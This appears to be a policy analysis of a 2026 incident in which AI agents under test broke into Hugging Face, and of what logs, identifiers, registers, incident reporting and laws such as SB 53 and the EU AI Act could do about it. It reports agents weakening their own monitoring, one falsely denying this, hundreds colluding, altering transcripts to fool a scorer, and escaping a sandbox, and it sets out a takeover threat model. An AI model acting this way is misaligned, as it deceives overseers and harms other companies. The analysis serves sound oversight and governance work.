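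On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Those two cases are minor compared with the July attack, but they matter for anyone who plans to replace approval with monitoring. The reasoning monitors were not running in July, and the obvious remedy of turning them on fails if an agent can weaken them while doing ordinary work. No agent in METR's collection had managed to do that. As with the shop's tests, an agent should not have permission to change whatever checks its work.

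### A warning about agents, or about the company running them?

Cotra sees the incident as a major warning about where agents are heading, and wrote, as quoted by Platformer, that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra's argument starts from how much agents' cheating had changed in six months. Earlier cheating typically involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and many looked for ways to falsify their records.

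Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Such agents could recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control as the company handed them more of its work. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first step, setting up a covert and lasting deployment, by about February 2027, but does not predict that a takeover will happen by then.

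On this view, better isolation is a "losing battle", as Cotra told Axios, because in six months agents that are just as inclined to cheat will be much better at finding holes. Developers need to learn how to train models that aren't inclined to cheat, and governments need to enforce common rules.

The "50%" is an impression, and there is no scale to check it against. The agents were also pursuing a test score, not power, and most made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Cotra's concern still partly holds, because agents pursuing only a score took over other people's computers to get it, and the skills they used to fool a scorer would also help them fool a human investigator.

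In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026), who also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, objects to describing the agents as "going rogue". Singh argues that the phrase treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI chose the agents' tasks, their safeguards and how much freedom they had. Someone can be responsible for keeping an agent within limits without predicting the exact route it will take.

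Singh attributes the failure to the way people divided up the evidence. Researchers saw odd behaviour in a transcript, security staff saw suspicious network traffic, and engineers saw a service crash. Each group dealt with its own problem. Repairing the service then became a reason to restart the tests, although nobody had worked out what the agents' cooperation meant for the whole experiment. Singh compares this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, engineers and managers had repeatedly judged a known fault acceptable before that disaster. Singh wants a safety team to have the power to refuse a restart, and wants the reasons for allowing one to be recorded in writing.

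The choice of description may have legal consequences too, because hacking law depends on whether someone acted "knowingly", as the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. For May, when one team saw one agent doing something odd, the company could fairly argue that no one had seen agents cooperate like this before and that the warnings are much easier to recognise in hindsight. That defence is weaker for 27 June, and weaker still for 7 July, when the company resumed the tests after finding that its agents had taken over a service.

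The two readings are compatible, since an agent's motives can explain what it attempted, and a company's decisions why it succeeded. The timeline of the July breach fits Singh's reading better, because OpenAI could have prevented the breach by acting on what its own staff had seen. Cotra's warning matters most if future agents hide the evidence that staff need, because good management may then not be enough.

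### What the tests can show about ordinary use

The July incident doesn't imply that an agent sorting an office's invoices is about to break into another company, and its proportions can't serve as an error rate for ordinary work. The agents in July had hacking tasks, many of them impossible, along with unusually large budgets and few safeguards. Most ran on a model that no customer could buy. Even within the test, only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents ever found the message board.

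OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is reassuring, but the company ran those experiments itself and calls some of them preliminary. The rate in ordinary use is probably even lower, because most customers' tasks are far less tempting than a hacking test, but nobody has published that rate.

Some of the causes are also present in ordinary work. The first agent to look for a way out had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet, not to hack a system, and people give agents tasks with missing files and broken links every day. The tendency to cheat is also not limited to OpenAI's models. Platformer cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

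Ordinary users may be less able than OpenAI was to find out what their agents have done. OpenAI had security staff on call, automatic alerts and detailed logs, and it still learned from the victim that its agents were responsible. A small firm whose agent entered another company's system might have none of these. It would depend on its supplier's safeguards, and on the other company noticing and working out whom to contact.

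## Which accountability mechanisms must exist before an incident to be of use?

Hugging Face worked out much of what the intruder in its servers had done in July, but it didn't learn whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward. The newsletter essay *The Courtesy Regime* argues that the public knows about failures like this one only because somebody volunteered the information.

An accountability mechanism added after an incident can help with the next one, but it may be too late to help with the first. Investigators cannot recover logs that were never kept, and they may never find the owner of an agent that had no identifier. A government can appoint investigators and pass new penalties afterwards, but the investigators will depend on records made at the time, and new penalties usually apply only to later conduct.

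Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such mechanisms to traffic lights and emergency lanes, which work regardless of who is driving, whereas driver training changes the driver. Developers can similarly train an agent to behave well, but identifiers, reporting channels and ways of reversing a transaction are outside the agent, so they can still help when the training has failed.

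### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier works like a number plate. Someone, perhaps the agent's supplier, checks the identity of the person or firm that will use the agent and links that identity to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and memory. The instance presents its identifier to every website, bank or other agent it deals with. The user's name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal claim, as internet providers do with customers' names in criminal investigations.

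Unlike cars, agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and even a "single" agent is often several instances running on several models, as the law article *How to Count AIs* points out. A good identifier would link each sub-agent to the agent that created it. A login token issued by one website can't do that, or show that the same agent has caused trouble elsewhere. An engineer fixing a fault needs to know which instance acted, though the responsible firm's name may be enough for a customer seeking a refund.

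Few agents were easy to identify at the end of 2025, when *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used ones. Seven had stable, published details that websites could use to recognise their traffic, while six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, the survey found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website check each signature against OpenAI's published key. A valid signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but identifying the customer behind it would still require OpenAI's records.

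Identifiers endanger privacy even when the names behind them stay confidential, because somebody has to collect and store those names. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could steal identifiers, or use leaked activity records to find valuable agents and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit most. The paper therefore doesn't recommend tying every agent to a legal identity.

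Investigators may sometimes be able to trace an agent that nobody registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, in material that the agent will read. The agent's vendor then searches its systems for the canary to find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests on real agents whose owners weren't trying to hide. For owners who are trying to hide, the paper offers canaries that survive paraphrasing, so that filtering them out also damages the agent's work. This is the best evidence that identification can wait until after an incident, but the method requires an agent that is still active and a vendor that can search what its agents have read. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there is no vendor to do the search.

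### Activity logs

A useful log records what the agent was asked to do, what it read, each action it took, the result, and any approval a person gave. Without a record of approvals, nobody can later tell whether the agent exceeded its permissions or a user approved the action and forgot.

Text logs are cheap to store. If each of agent B's 2,000 daily actions took up 10 kilobytes, a year of logs would come to about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Logs with screenshots would be far larger, but storage would still be unlikely to stop a small firm from keeping them. The greater danger is that an agent that handles customers' letters and passwords can leave copies of both in its logs. A firm can reduce this risk by removing passwords and limiting who may read the rest.

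Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence of an incident. The Australian government didn't hear about June's Medicare breach until September, and a firm that kept its logs for 30 days would have deleted those from June by then.

Reading logs costs much more than keeping them. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI says it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in the same article that keeping close tabs on logs is "101 of agent monitoring". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A small firm could reasonably keep every log and read only a sample, because it can go back to the unread ones after a complaint.

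An agent must also be unable to change its own log. After the incident of altered transcripts in July, METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six summarised their reasoning but gave no details of the tools they had used. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. These counts include only what developers disclose, so some companies may keep good logs that customers don't see. The company's own investigators could use those logs, but a customer would have to ask for them.

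Records kept by others can partly replace a missing agent log. A bank's records show when a payment left and where it went, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from data on its own servers. Neither source includes the instruction the agent was following or the reasoning behind its actions. Rerunning the same model on the same task may show how it tends to behave, but can't establish what it did during the incident.

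### Registers of models and agents

Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes two registers, one for frontier models (the most advanced ones) and one for autonomous agents. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, also co-wrote the paper with Chan, so the two papers' proposals are not independent.

The model register would be confidential to the government. Before deploying a frontier model in the country, a developer would disclose the model's size, its training data, the computing power used to build it, the tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about its abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test to be registered. Hadfield argues that governments can't regulate what they can't see, and that most of the people who could settle disputes about AI's dangers work at companies and are bound to secrecy.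 People who think the dangers are exaggerated could also support the register, since the disclosures might show that no further rules are needed.

The agent register would be public because its main users would be people with a legal claim. Anyone who wants to sue a company can look up the address where it must accept legal papers. Hadfield wants the same for agents, so that a business that has a contract with an agent can find the person or firm responsible for it. Companies could build private registers, but those would bind only their members.

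Buyers would enforce both registers. A business would face penalties for using an unregistered model or dealing with an unregistered agent, just as an employer can for failing to check that a worker is allowed to work. Registration would also give the government what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If a model turned out to be dangerous, the government could suspend its registration, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using it.

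Suspending a widely used AI model could stop the agents of thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate to do it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Revoking a single agent's registration would harm far fewer uninvolved businesses, but officials would first have to identify the agent.

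Few companies would have to register frontier models, because few train them. A register of agents could include every shop that uses a purchasing agent, unless the law made suppliers register agents for their customers. At the time of Hadfield's paper, the United States had no register specifically for AI, while China had registers for algorithms and chatbots.

A government can use an agent register to identify the owner of an agent involved in an incident only if the agent was registered beforehand. It can create a model register after the incident and still learn about the model involved, provided the developer kept good documentation.

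### Incident reporting

Developers often can't see the harm their agents do elsewhere. If one company's agent passes malicious instructions to another company's agent, the damage appears only at the second company. Chan and colleagues therefore want reports from anyone who deals with an agent, including other agents. Such reports may be the only warning about agents that people run on their own computers, where no supplier monitors them.

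A reporting system also needs staff to sort the reports and act on them. Agents can write convincing false reports in large numbers, which an attacker could use to distract a regulator from a real incident. Honest companies may not report incidents for fear of looking unsafe. Aviation deals with that fear by keeping some reports confidential, which helps the industry learn but means the public learns less about who was at fault.

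Eighteen of the 30 agents in the Index came from developers with a programme that invites outsiders to report security flaws. Duties to report to a government are much less consistent. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026 under the Act and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

A government that opens a reporting channel within days of an incident can still collect useful accounts of it, but too late to prevent it. Without earlier reports to compare it with, nobody can tell whether the incident was isolated or one of many. After a workshop in August 2026 that Hadfield co-hosted, AI Frontiers published a proposal for "model deployment cards", on which developers would report how their agents behave once customers are using them. Regular reports would allow that comparison, and nobody could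 properly reconstruct them after an incident.

### Independent investigation

METR published its proposal for investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

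Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were running, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also look for deception and for collusion between agents, and ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Investigators would then look for the cause. Particular training runs may have rewarded the behaviour, or it may have appeared suddenly. The difference matters for prevention, because the developer's planned fix might block one route to the behaviour without removing the tendency.

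For this, METR thinks investigators need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or reconstruct the incident in its original environment
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

The most thorough investigations would also use ablation, in which a developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner from a narrower one. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was much closer to the narrower kind. It could reveal little about how training had produced the behaviour because it left out the earlier incidents during training.

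Access on this scale exposes trade secrets and creates new targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key was for public models, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost, but a key to an unreleased model would be far more valuable.

Companies have begun to make standing arrangements for outside assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors who will work on site, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who already know the systems should save time after an incident. But the programme is voluntary, and a company that most needed investigating might not have one.

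A government could appoint investigators after an incident and give them legal powers that METR lacks, but they could not examine a model that the developer had deleted or training data that nobody had kept. A rule requiring companies to preserve both after a serious incident would cost little compared with the investigation. To work, it must be in force and known to staff before anyone starts cleaning up after the incident. OpenAI's rebuilding of the crashed service in July, for example, erased the agents' first message board.

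### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

OpenAI can now halt the output of models working on a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system connects all the company's research workloads that run models, and it stops their output if Control Room fails. Such a failure could interrupt much harmless research, but that seems better than letting the models keep running without the system.

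The 35 seconds start only after the decision is made, and making the decision takes longer than that. According to The Decoder's figures, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

| Delay | Actions at that average pace |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds, from decision to halt | About 3 |
| 30 minutes, OpenAI's target for raising an alert | About 150 |
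| 5 hours 34 minutes, from the alert on 19 July until staff began stopping the tests | About 1,600 |

The real pace was surely uneven, but further work on the 35 seconds would gain almost nothing compared with quicker detection and quicker decisions.

Customers need stop controls of their own. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that act autonomously. Some business platforms only allowed customers to stop every agent at once, which a manager may hesitate to do when one agent is behaving oddly.

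Chan and colleagues also suggest giving agents a separate channel into online services, so that in an emergency a bank could close it without cutting off its human customers. They think this may need early action, because agents that struggle with websites built for people have a reason to use such a channel but will need it less as they improve.

Undoing an agent's action, which Chan and colleagues call a rollback, depends on arrangements that often exist already. Banks can void fraudulent payments, and US law lets people dispute fraudulent credit card charges. If reversal is easy, though, sellers can't plan around orders that may be reversed, and users who expect a refund may watch their agents less carefully. Chan and colleagues suggest that users pay for the protection through insurance premiums or bear part of each loss. Some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, can't be reversed.

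Adding a stop button after an incident helps only if the agent is still running. The agent's actions can sometimes be undone later, if a backup exists or the bank still holds the money.

### What people can add later

| Mechanism | Value for an incident that has already happened | What has to exist beforehand | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Little, unless the agent is still active and its vendor can trace it | Verified owners, and businesses that check identifiers | Loss of privacy, stolen identifiers |
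| Activity logs | None, though other people's records may fill some gaps | The logs themselves, kept long enough and out of the agent's reach | Stored secrets, the cost of reading |
| Model register | Some | The developer's own documentation | Paperwork, leaked trade secrets |
| Agent register | None for finding an unregistered agent's owner | An entry for the agent | Burden on small firms |
| Incident reporting | Good for learning what happened, too late as a warning | Somebody who noticed | False reports, damaged reputations |
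| Independent investigation | High, if the records survive | Logs, the model and its training data | Leaks, weeks of work |
| Means to stop an agent | None once the agent has finished | A control that staff have tested | Harmless work interrupted by false alarms |
| Means to undo an action | Depends on the action | A backup, a delay or a cooperative bank | Careless users, uncertainty for sellers |
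| New penalties | Usually none | A law in force at the time | Rules written in anger |

The case for building early is strongest for logs. Nothing fully replaces them, and investigations and reports are much less useful without them. Logs are also among the easiest mechanisms to correct if the first version is poor, because a firm can soon change what it records without anyone else's permission.

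Identifiers are harder to correct. They work only when many businesses recognise the same ones, and changing the system later means persuading all of those businesses to switch. Chan and colleagues cite an example from the internet's history. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally brought it down worldwide, because the protocol that directs internet traffic lets any network announce a route without proving that it is valid. A version that verifies routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. A government that imposed one identifier format on all agents now could be stuck with its flaws for decades. It could avoid much of that risk by requiring that agents be traceable and leaving the format open, though some systems would be incompatible in the meantime.

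### One unauthorised payment

One of the online shop's three agents buys packaging. A wholesaler emails it a quotation for $4,800 of boxes. The agent mistakes the quotation for an order that somebody at the shop has already approved, so it accepts and pays, although its instructions allow it to spend only up to $500 without approval.

With the mechanisms in place, the wholesaler's system checks the agent's identifier against the register and finds the shop's legal name and address. The payment waits overnight because it is unusually large. In the morning the bookkeeper sees it, cancels it and pauses the purchasing agent, while the other two agents keep working. The log contains the quotation and the agent's reasoning, but no record that anyone approved the payment. The shop reports the error to the agent's supplier, which searches its records and finds that eleven other customers have had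 the same problem since a model update the week before. An investigator runs the old and new models on the same quotation, and only the new one pays. The wholesaler has lost a sale, but it knows whom to call and hasn't yet packed the order.

Without these mechanisms, the bookkeeper doesn't find the payment until the end of the month. All three agents used the same login, so it isn't clear which of them paid, and the supplier kept no record of their work. The wholesaler saw what looked like a person using Chrome, shipped the boxes three weeks ago and considers the contract valid. The shop can't show that nobody approved the purchase. The bank can confirm the date, amount and recipient, but the wholesaler won't return the money. The eleven other customers each assume that one of their own staff made a mistake.

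The shop could have prevented most of this alone with separate logins, a saved log and an overnight delay on large payments. These measures need no register or cooperation from other firms, which Chan and colleagues note is true of oversight and rollback tools generally. Finding the eleven other cases requires a supplier that keeps records and someone to report the first case. The shop can still hire an investigator that afternoon, but the only evidence will be a bank statement, a stack of boxes and three agents that share a password.

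## How did laws written before the 2026 incidents perform?

California's law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack on their own. The law lists both dangers, but OpenAI had no clear duty to tell the state. The European Union had a similar rule, and OpenAI did report the break-in there, although it hardly fits the EU's definition of an incident.

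### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

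A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around its supervision. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

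SB 53 mostly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. None of its requirements are specific to agents, and it doesn't require developers to give their agents identifiers or log their actions.

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident.

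| What counts as a critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or removing them, if it "results in death or bodily injury" | No. Nobody was hurt |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No. The conduct fits, but the harm was far too small |
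| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents did two of the three, but they hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

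The OpenAI incident comes closer to fitting the deception category in California's AI law than most accounts suggest. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to that category, and only when a developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and some agents altered their transcripts during it without anyone having asked them to. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

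OpenAI would still have had good arguments against reporting. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as the developer's "monitoring", and the alterations investigators found were small. The company could also have denied that the alterations showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thinks no developer can confidently judge whether that risk has materially increased.

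The term "frontier model" may also not cover the internal research model that most of the agents in the attack ran on. Public information doesn't show whether OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. If OpenAI used fewer, that model's conduct wouldn't count under any of the four headings.

Besides its reporting duty, SB 53 prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk and requires them to follow their published frameworks. A developer can violate either rule without anyone being hurt. These rules could prove more useful than the reporting duty, because California has since accused OpenAI of misleading the public and ignoring its own internal policies. However, the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's older laws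 on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Which definition would have covered the break-in?

A year before the attack, California's legislature was considering a broader definition of a reportable incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the bill as it stood in July 2025. In that version, loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception counted even without proof of catastrophic risk. The reporting duty also covered all of a large developer's foundation models, regardless of how much computing power each had used. Since the agents copied four private collections of code, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under this draft.

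Lawmakers removed that wording before the bill became law. KQED reports that they softened the bill to overcome industry resistance. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, still considers the law strong and says the aim was a meaningful bill that Governor Newsom would sign. That is a fair defence, because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. But the gap in SB 53 still came at least partly from political bargaining, rather than entirely from lawmakers' inability to foresee an attack like this one.

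Two newer proposals would also cover the break-in. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's suggested wording, which would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. LawAI's proposal goes further and would require developers to report any autonomous cyberattack and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows.

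Applied to events in May, June and July, the definitions give quite different results.

| Event | SB 53 as enacted | July 2025 draft | OpenAI's proposal | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a closed test reach the internet (May) | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Agents flood the RubyGems software registry, some trying to steal users' credentials (May) | No | Perhaps | Probably | Yes |
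| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service (June) | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the warning signs inside the company that preceded it. LawAI's wording covers all four events but would produce many more reports. Agents routinely get around small restrictions to finish a task, so a state office could receive hundreds of trivial reports unless it set a minimum level of seriousness. LawAI prefers to base reporting on events that anyone can observe, so that developers can tell whether they have to report. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

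Even with a better definition, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have been too late if counted from OpenAI's security alert of 27 June. The report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. Counted from the first sighting in late May, the deadline would have fallen about a month before the attack.

It is also unclear what the state would have done with an early report. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report, and the office can't warn other developers. An early report might have helped mainly inside OpenAI, because somebody would have had to gather what different teams knew to write it.

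Newsom has since issued Executive Order N-9-26, which directs a state agency to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. LawAI wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony, and wants developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the 2026 legislative session, so lawmakers will probably have to take up any amendment in 2027.

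Some people distrust OpenAI's motives for seeking more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says tougher rules could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. The risk is real but depends on who has to comply. If California puts the new duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, they won't burden smaller companies. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be needed even if they help OpenAI.

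### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Counted from the 27 June alert, the 72-hour deadline would have been 30 June, eleven days before the attack.

The Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, however, so it didn't apply in July. Its definition of an incident had also changed. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That describes the July attack fairly well. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. A short reporting deadline is of little use if the developer doesn't have to report the incident.

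### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

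An incident is serious under the Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a tool that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models but didn't adapt the definition. The Hugging Face break-in could plausibly meet it only as harm to property, but the Act seems to use "property" to mean physical objects, and nobody reported physical damage.

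The Commission had already tried to close this gap. Its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, and mention cyberattacks as an example. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach. The code is voluntary and the guidelines don't bind courts, but together they gave OpenAI a strong reason to report, and it did. EU officials may also pass such information to their American counterparts, so California could conceivably learn from them about an incident at a San Francisco company.

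The same reading would arguably have covered the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not report. A report on it might have warned the AI Office two months before the incident it did receive a report on, which was already world news. Legal uncertainty may explain the difference, as LawAI suggests, but a company also has little to lose by reporting what everyone already knows.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal testing?

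The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers believe this exemption covers such tests. Their case is strongest for the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were taking part in a test, and lawmakers did not want to regulate laboratories before they had a product to sell.

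The main difficulty for this argument is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had begun working together the day before the release. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act. On that reading, OpenAI had to report all the relevant information, and a report that left out the model behind most of the attack would have made little sense.

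The Act also requires providers to test their most capable models by attacking them or trying to make them misbehave. It would be odd if a law that demands dangerous tests did not cover a test that harms another company. Some legal scholars add that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though the Commission can't enforce the rules until the model launches.

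These arguments probably mean that the July case had to be reported. They would be much weaker if every agent had run on a model that the company never intended to sell, and a developer could choose to run its riskiest tests only on such models. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report incidents involving purely internal models whenever the effects in the EU are substantial, but doubts that the current Act covers such incidents.

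California's SB 53 clearly applies to internal models, but three of its four incident categories require injury or enormous damage. The EU's guidelines include cyberattacks that injure nobody, but the Act may not apply to internal models. A law with California's scope and the EU's list of incidents would clearly have covered the break-in.

### How governments responded

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The main legal responses came over the next four and a half months.

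| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 13 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 21 August | 31 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 24 August | 34 | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| 30 September | 71 | California serves a subpoena |
| 12 November | 114 | Four nonprofits sue five AI developers |
| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI |
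| 4 December | 136 | News reports say the European Commission plans formal investigations; three proposals are before the US Congress |

The attorneys general acted quickly because they relied on powers they already had. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They listed eleven kinds of records for the company to preserve, warned that courts could penalise it for losing any, and demanded protection for whistleblowers. The letter was useful because no AI law had clearly required OpenAI to keep this evidence, but it came a month after the company had erased the agents' first message board.

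The letter also told OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. The demand is understandable, but developers also use such tests to learn what their agents can do, and the AI Act requires similar testing. A company that paused these tests for long could have trouble meeting its duties under the Act.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed the letter with a subpoena. California opened its own investigation in September and sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper supervision. It also alleges that the company's promises of strict control and constant oversight misled the public.

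During California's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state therefore learned more about the number of incidents from a subpoena than from a reporting law that had been in force since January. Even so, it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

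OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has disclosed more than any law clearly required, and other companies may have disclosed less because they looked less carefully.

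The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer the company misled. But the state has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and such an order would matter much more.

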